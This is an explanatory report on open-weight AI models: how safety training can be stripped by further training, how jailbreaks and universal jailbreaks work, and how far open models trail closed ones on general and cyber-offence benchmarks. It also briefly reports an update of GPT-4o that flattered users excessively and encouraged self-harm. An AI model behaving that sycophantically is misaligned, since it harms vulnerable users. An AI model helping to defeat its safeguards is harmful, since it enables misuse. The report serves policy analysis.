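# Open-weight AI models after release, and how long jailbreaks last

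## Weights, safety training and jailbreaks: the argument in outline

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, which may be a website, an app, or an API (application programming interface) that lets other software send the model inputs and receive its outputs. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France publish open-weight models. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed but has also published an open-weight model named gpt-oss. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control who uses it or for what, and companies, researchers and governments disagree about the implications.

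An "open-weight" model discloses less than an "open-source" one, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose developers disclose the training data, the code and the resulting weights. Open-weight models lie in between because their developers publish the weights but not the methods behind them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without the code and the data. Withholding these does little to prevent misuse, however, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and to change it.

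### From weights to an assistant

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | preceding tokens; θ). Here θ stands for the weights, a very long list of numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determines the model's output for any input. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

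This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as though the first had come from an exam paper. It has no settled tendency to refuse anything, so it will continue a description of a nerve agent much as it would any other text, and how well it does so depends on its training data.

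Developers turn a base model into an assistant with a further, much shorter round of training. They show the model example conversations, then reward the responses that human raters or another model rank higher. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights that pretraining set, from θ to θ + Δ, and there is no separate set of weights for refusals that a developer could lock.

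*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers then find this knowledge hard to remove. An assistant that refuses to discuss how to culture a pathogen therefore probably still has in its weights whatever it learned about the subject. Safety training, which comes after pretraining, changes how the model responds to requests much more than it changes what the model is able to do. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, for whatever purpose they choose.

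### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers of closed models supplement refusals with system-level safeguards, which are protections around a model rather than in its weights. A classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) may screen what users type and what the main model produces. Staff and software monitor for patterns of misuse. The developer bans offending accounts and, for some services, checks who its customers are. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes this layering as defence-in-depth, in which the developer expects each safeguard to fail sometimes and hopes the others will catch what one misses.

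All these outer layers run on the developer's computers and are not included in the file that a person downloads. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but a user who doesn't want the classifier can leave it switched off. Licences offer little more protection. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade it. The only safeguards that stay with an open-weight model are therefore those the developer built into the weights before release, through the choice of training data and safety training.

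Providers of closed models have close to full control over how people deploy them, but less over how people use them, because people do get the models to misbehave. Brookings credits providers with full control over both, which overstates their control over use.

### Three ways to a model that does not refuse

Reports about AI misuse often run together three situations that leave the developer in quite different positions.

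A developer may publish a model without safety training, in which case there is no safeguard to defeat. The model might be a base model, meant for researchers or for companies that want to do their own training, or an assistant that the developer deliberately trained to comply with every request.

Or a developer may publish a model with safety training that someone else then removes. Tampering means changing a model's weights, by further training or direct editing, to undo its safeguards. People have tampered with large numbers of open-weight text models and shared the results. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users trained a model further for a harmless purpose and weakened its refusals without noticing. In that research, standard evaluations often missed the damage.

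The term "uncensored model" covers both models that never had safety training and models that have lost their refusals. The difference hardly matters to the person running the model, but it matters to a regulator, because a single developer decides whether to give a model safety training, while anyone who downloads a safety-trained model can decide to remove its refusals.

A jailbreak is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing its weights. Jailbreaking a closed model affects a single conversation on the developer's computers, and the next conversation starts with the safeguards in place. The attacker has to repeat the jailbreak each time, under any monitoring there is, and the developer may meanwhile change the classifiers or retrain the model. A universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain,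 is more serious because the attacker has to find it only once and can then ask whatever they want until it stops working.

These categories overlap somewhat. Jailbreaks also work on open-weight models, although someone who has the weights does not need a jailbreak. And some developers let customers train a closed model further through an API. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists this in its report on widely available weights as one way users have got round the safeguards of closed models. The further training changes the weights, but they stay with the developer, who can delete them.

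### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument about open-weight models comes down to four premises:

1. Open-weight models follow closed ones in capability after a lag, and the lag is shrinking.
2. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards in them.
4. The safeguards on closed models fail at times, but the developer can repair them.

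If all four hold, open-weight models will later be able to do what closed models can do today, with no safeguards that can stop a determined user, and that capability will remain available. The imperfect safeguards on closed models then mainly delay such access. The argument works even if the lag between closed and open-weight models stays constant. A shrinking lag only reduces the time defenders have to prepare.

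People draw two rival policy conclusions from this. One is that governments and developers should restrict the release of dangerous models, because nobody can reverse a release. The other is that society should accept that these capabilities will spread and use the time it has to prepare for them.

Few people in the debate hold either view in its pure form. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* but asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The companies that signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Özcan and colleagues want both tiered release based on demonstrated safety and public investment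 in preparedness. All sides have financial interests, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes critics who see regulatory capture in the safety case. The critics may be right about the motives, but motives do not determine whether the premises are true.

Each conclusion also depends on a condition that is not among the four. Restriction works only if it reaches every developer able to build the model in question. Amodei concedes this, writing that testing would have to be global and have the Chinese government's cooperation. From the other side of the debate, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American restrictions would leave foreign models available to everyone except Americans. Preparation works only if defenders can build their defences within the lag. That may be possible for software, but Amodei fears it is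 not for biology, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well.

The premises also do not establish how much harm would follow. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test, weaponise and release an agent. NTIA defines the marginal risk of open weights as the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies, such as search engines, already pose. By that definition, a model without refusals adds little risk if it offers no more than a good library, even if it cannot be recalled.

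### What would count against each premise

The premises are all empirical, at least in part, and some are much easier to test than others.

The claim that open-weight models trail the frontier by a shrinking lag depends on measurement. Estimates put the lag at months rather than years. The claim would be in doubt if the lag held steady or grew over several generations of models, or if open-weight models kept pace on public benchmarks but fell well behind on the tasks that pose the danger. Özcan and colleagues already saw mixed signals in 2025, when DeepSeek was closing the gap but Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. The lag also depends on companies choosing to publish weights, which they do because it suits them. If it stopped suiting those with the strongest models, the lag could grow even if nobody's ability to build models had changed.

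The claim about recall is partly a matter of logic. A developer can take a file down from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but not from the disks of people who have already copied it. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive takedown requests. How many people can use the surviving copies is an empirical question. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Evidence that recall can work in practice would be a capable model that dropped out of use after its developer withdrew it, or a generation of models so large that only a few cooperative cloud companies could run them.

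The premise that anyone can strip safeguards from weights is almost certainly true in the strictest sense. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. How expensive developers can make this is an open question. It currently costs little, and Guerra and her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" on the open-weight models they tested. If removing a safeguard cost about as much as training a comparable model, the premise would no longer hold in practice. Data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, also challenges the premise, because removing a refusal gains an attacker nothing if the model lacks the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has markedly reduced what some models know about biological risks, but that one attempt on gpt-oss did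 not work. Developers can test this premise before release by attacking their own model, but they can't do the same for the premise about recall, because nobody can find out how far weights will spread without publishing them.

The premise about closed models is that their safeguards fail but developers can repair them. Hardly anyone disputes the first part; skilled attackers still get past the safeguards often, according to the International AI Safety Report. The argument depends on the second part. Developers can change a closed model after release. In April 2025, when outside evaluators found an update of GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss. But withdrawing a faulty update is easier than fixing a jailbreak. If attackers found new universal jailbreaks faster than developers patched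 the old ones, or if a patch stopped only the exact wording that someone had reported, closed models would not be repairable in practice. The signatories of NVIDIA's letter add that closed models can be breached. If a thief copied a closed model's weights, its developer would be no more able to repair that copy than the publisher of an open-weight model would be. A patch also does nothing about answers that an attacker has already saved.

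## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Measuring how many months one model trails another requires a scale for comparing them and a rule for deciding when the later one has caught up. The scale comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a method for scoring the answers. No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so people who track the lag usually combine several. The rule matters about as much as the choice of benchmarks, since a stricter rule can increase the measured lag from four months to six with the same models and scores.

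### The lag on a general index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model available by then and finds the most recent date on which the highest-scoring model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. Epoch averages these daily lags over the whole period.

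"Not significantly better" has an exact meaning here. An ECI score is an estimate, and it would come out somewhat differently with other benchmark results behind it. To find out how differently, Epoch draws results at random from its full collection, putting each one back before it draws the next, and recalculates every model's score from the new collection. It does this repeatedly, a technique that statisticians call bootstrapping. If the open-weight model outscores the closed one in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. Writing o(t) for the best open-weight model on day t and f(s) for the leading model on an earlier day s:

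lag(t) = t − (the latest s for which o(t) outscores f(s) in at least 5% of samples)

The rule is generous to open-weight models, because one that loses in 19 samples out of 20 still counts as level.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag by this rule averaged four months. It would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the six-month figure seems closer to what people usually mean by "behind".

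In an earlier estimate, published in October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at three months and about 7 points for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The points in the two editions are not directly comparable. The scale must have changed, because the same model, OpenAI's o3, scores about 144 in the earlier table and 147 in the later one, while GPT-5 scores 150 in both. The gaps in months are easier to compare, but the earlier figure averages nearly three years, which can hide a lot of change, and the later one covers only five months.

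### One model worked through

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. These are its score and those of some closed models that led the index before it, from the table that Epoch AI published with its May estimate:

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38–157.62 |
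| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 150.15–162.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 | 152.40–163.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 155.08–165.39 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 and lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Under the strict rule, the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a lag of about five months. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the last closed leader that Kimi K2.6 beats, would give a lag of more than eight months. Epoch counts from the later date because the frontier stayed at GPT-5's level until then.

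Kimi K2.6's confidence interval, 148.44 to 159.28, makes the five-month lag much less certain. If the closed models' scores are exactly right, a score at the bottom of that interval would put Kimi K2.6 below GPT-5 and increase the lag to more than eight months. A score at the top would put it above every closed model in the table, so there would be no lag.

However, that calculation exaggerates the uncertainty. Every interval in the table extends roughly three or four points down and seven or eight points up, which suggests that the models' errors are correlated. A different set of benchmark results that raised Kimi K2.6 to 159 would probably raise Gemini 3 Pro too. Epoch accounts for this by comparing the two models within each sample. The 5% rule can still change the estimated lag considerably. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in one sample out of twenty, but beat Claude Opus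 4.6 in fewer, its lag would be 74 days.

The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, has a score of 148.22, a little below GPT-5. Measured from that model, the strict lag was 255 days on 19 April, and Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153 days the next day. An estimate from a single date, or for a single model, therefore depends heavily on whether a good open-weight model has just come out, which is why the lag is averaged over every day.

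### Private tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. Public benchmark questions circulate on the internet and can get into a model's training data by accident. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known benchmark rises. Both raise the score by more than they improve the model's ability on new tasks, and Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may do more of this adjusting.

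A second way of measuring the lag allows a direct comparison of public and private benchmarks. It measures the time between when a closed model first passes a given score on a benchmark and when an open-weight model first passes the same score, usually using scores five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several of these thresholds, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such pairs, the lag in the first half of 2026 is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

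The private figure may be somewhat too high. People who want to keep their questions from a developer in China often test its model on another company's servers, and a badly configured server can lower the score. Some of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and closed models may have been exposed to some ARC-AGI puzzles through their APIs, which would make closed models look stronger than they are. The method also introduces some selection bias, because the first model to pass a threshold tends to have had a lucky run, and testers run more closed models than open-weight ones. These problems do not obviously explain the four-month difference between public and private tests.

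A government evaluation supports this. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

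To combine results from different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an unknown ability a, each task has an unknown difficulty d, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best fit the results. Its overall comparison used 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model 400 points ahead of another on CAISI's scale has ten times the odds of solving any given task. The method's advantage is that a model can get a credible score without being run on every benchmark, provided it shares enough tasks with the others.

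The individual scores show how much the choice of test matters. Here are some of them, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
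| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it does not separate them. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Leaked or over-practised questions on the public test could explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but PortBench is also harder for GLM-5.2, and hard tests separate strong models better than easy ones. The gap is also large on the two hacking benchmarks in the table, which are public.

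The gap is similar on a task that few developers would have trained for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

The other limitation is that a closed model can't get an ECI score without enough public benchmark results, so models that nobody outside the company has tested are left out. Leading developers do not always release their strongest models, whether for safety, for commercial reasons or to hide their progress from competitors. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that arrives four months after the release is seven months behind. This matters a great deal when estimating how long defenders with early access have to prepare, because they can start before the public release,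 but it matters less when asking what the public can get from closed models today.

The published lags also assume that the user can run the best open-weight model at full strength. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla. In that report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor is 23 points below. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it needs at least 64 processors. The lag is therefore longer for someone with a good home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI put it at a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware.

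### Cyber capability

General indexes measure many harmless skills, such as school mathematics. The lag on dangerous tasks matters more for misuse, and the best measurements of it concern hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from two quite different kinds of test on the two leading open-weight models of spring and early summer 2026.

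The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from those for a technically minded beginner (18 tasks) to those for an expert with more than ten years' experience (8 tasks). Models got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

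The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then made little further progress, finishing about where Opus 4.5 does. That puts it just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is therefore the lag of the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek's lag on the range was longer.

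AISI gives the range results less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range either because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also thinks its results slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

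Runs with the same token limit differ in price from model to model. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model some 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs might make up for part of the lag if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

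CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of Opus 4.6, which is a little over four months older. It used the two hacking benchmarks in the table above and some older ones. AISI got the same result on its narrow tasks, and because the two institutes used different tasks, their agreement adds some support to the finding. CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests, so refusals by those safeguards did not make the closed models look weaker.

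In a separate study, researchers timed ten security professionals on offensive tasks to estimate how long a task has to take a human before a model fails it half the time. 4o4-ai reproduces a summary from *Import AI*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that puts GLM-5, from February 2026, at 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. This figure is second-hand but consistent with the others.

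Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment, which was updated in August. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

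The averages understate the gap on ExploitBench's most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern from separate tests. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 on a suite where GLM-5.2 had solved no challenges, but on a harder suite it found promising leads without turning any into a verified attack.

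The two institutes did not convert their Kimi K3 results into months, but the results suggest that it is roughly three to five months behind closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2, which was level with February's Opus 4.6, and below the 40.7% that CAISI measured for April's GPT-5.5. This estimate rests on one benchmark, and the two institutes' joint test gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score than CAISI's own test had.

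Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, puts it where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier.

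### Whether the lag is shrinking

All of these measurements put the lag at months rather than years, from about two months on the index most favourable to open-weight models to about ten on private tests. They support that part of the first premise. Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure and the starting date.

The average gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's general index went from three months to four, an increase Epoch itself calls slight. The change is small enough to be an accident of release timing, so it is weak evidence that the gap is growing, but it doesn't suggest that the gap is shrinking. The threshold method shows a clearer increase since January 2025, on both public and private benchmarks. The start of that period may be misleading, though. OpenAI had only just introduced o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering,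 and DeepSeek was unusually fast to reproduce that advance with DeepSeek-R1. The trend therefore starts from the smallest gap on record and would tend to rise from there.

Starting the comparison one month earlier gives the opposite impression. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. For each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, it finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, trailed its closed match by 9.8 months, the widest gap in the series. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, trailed by 2.2 months, and GLM-5.2 by 3.4. The lag has therefore shrunk by more than half since its peak. But the index scores all models on today's hard tests, including old ones that score near the bottom, where differences are mostly noise.

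Artificial Analysis also changes its index sometimes, so comparisons over several years need a fixed version. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a comparison by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka that uses one. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) was 71 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 days behind, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag has not fallen steadily, and the newest of these models was about as close to the frontier as Llama 3.1 had been more than two years earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 because time had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

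Mozilla makes the boldest claim that the lag is shrinking. It uses measurements from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind on this scale and calculates that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. That is possible, but two fitted curves are limited evidence for it, and Mozilla campaigns for open models and has described its report as partly advocacy.

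The best evidence for a shrinking lag is in cyber capability, where a shorter lag would also do the most harm. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those of 2026. AISI ran both sets of tests and chose the subset of narrow tasks to allow comparison over time. Still, the two ranges overlap slightly, the 2025 results come from internal evaluations, and the 2026 figure depends on two models. Epoch's later estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 does not show that the lag has started to grow again, because Epoch combines different tests in a different way. A second AISI figure on the same tasks would be better evidence of the trend than any comparison between the two organisations' figures.

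All of these numbers are also limited because they look backwards, measuring how long ago a closed model was as good as a given open-weight model. Defenders want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model, which nobody can observe until it happens. The two lags are the same only while the frontier moves at a steady pace. If closed models suddenly get much better, the lag behind last winter's models stays as short as before, but open-weight models fall further behind the newest ones.

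In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 appeared two months later and matched models from before the jumps. AISI warns that the lag of 4 to 7 months it found earlier does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce them. If that lag held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026.

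The evidence on whether an open-weight model caught up is mixed. Kimi K3's record on code execution shows that it was still well short in July. GLM-5.3's lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's index is harder to interpret. Counted back from the model's release, the lag puts it level with closed models from the winter, before the jump, but counted back from when Epoch published the figure, it puts it level with those from March or April. A later result is more favourable to open-weight models. The evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only partners that OpenAI trusts can use. However, the models followed multi-step instructions,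 which is easier than planning an attack alone, and The Geek is a minor outlet. The result suggests that open-weight models may have closed much of the gap by the end of the year, at least on tasks where someone else does the planning.

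## Why open-weight developers catch up, and what could widen the lag

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed models even though most of their developers have far less compute, the computing power used to train and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Open-weight developers keep up partly because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. They also learn from the leaders, sometimes by training on answers from the leaders' models.

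### Falling costs help the leaders too

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In both cases the cost fell by a factor of three to four a year, because chips improved and researchers found training methods that need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use these cases to introduce a simple theory of how capabilities spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

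The theory treats a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer invests in training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, a given amount of money buys more computer operations, and a given number of operations yields more performance. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Because this applies to the largest budgets too, the biggest spenders reach a new capability first. Smaller companies reach it later and individuals later still, by which time the biggest spenders have reached newer ones.

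An example with invented numbers shows why followers can keep catching up without overtaking. Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on training every year, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples each year. The table shows what each company's training would have cost at year 0 prices, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 300 |
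| 2 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 2,700 |

The follower passes 1,000, where the leader started, shortly after year 2. By then the leader is beyond 9,000. If R is the ratio of the two budgets and g is the factor by which each company's figure grows in a year, then

lag = ln R / ln g

With R = 10 and g = 3, the lag is 2.1 years, or 25 months. The follower reaches each level 25 months after the leader.

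If both companies also double their spending every year, g rises to 6 and the lag falls to 15 months, although the leader still has ten times as much compute. A shorter lag may therefore mean only that the whole field is moving faster.

Cheaper compute can't be the whole explanation, because even 15 months is longer than the lag of roughly 4 to 10 months that most measurements find. Total budgets may exaggerate the difference in training compute, since leaders also use compute to serve far more customers. But Epoch's estimates of the training compute for OpenAI's o1 and for DeepSeek-R1 also differ about tenfold (the o1 figure is speculative), and DeepSeek followed within months.

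### Published methods and people who change jobs

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Once one company has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying, even if they must work out the details themselves. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Within months of o1's release, several companies had built reasoning models, some with several times less training compute.

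Leading developers have become more secretive to protect their advantage. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that efficiency improvements had come to spread mainly through employees who switch companies.

Epoch AI doubts that any of this favours followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Researchers move between OpenAI and Mistral in both directions, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Leaders can also read whatever open-weight developers publish. Some methods also help more at larger scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while some other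 improvements barely depend on scale.

Copying also takes time. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would be improving its own models in the meantime.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation gives followers an advantage over leaders, because only followers have a stronger model to learn from. A follower sends the stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the responses. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the stronger model can write new training examples, spell out its reasoning for the weaker one to imitate, or remove errors from existing data. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts at a task, which is valuable when success is hard to check, as when a model translates a whole program into another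 programming language.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

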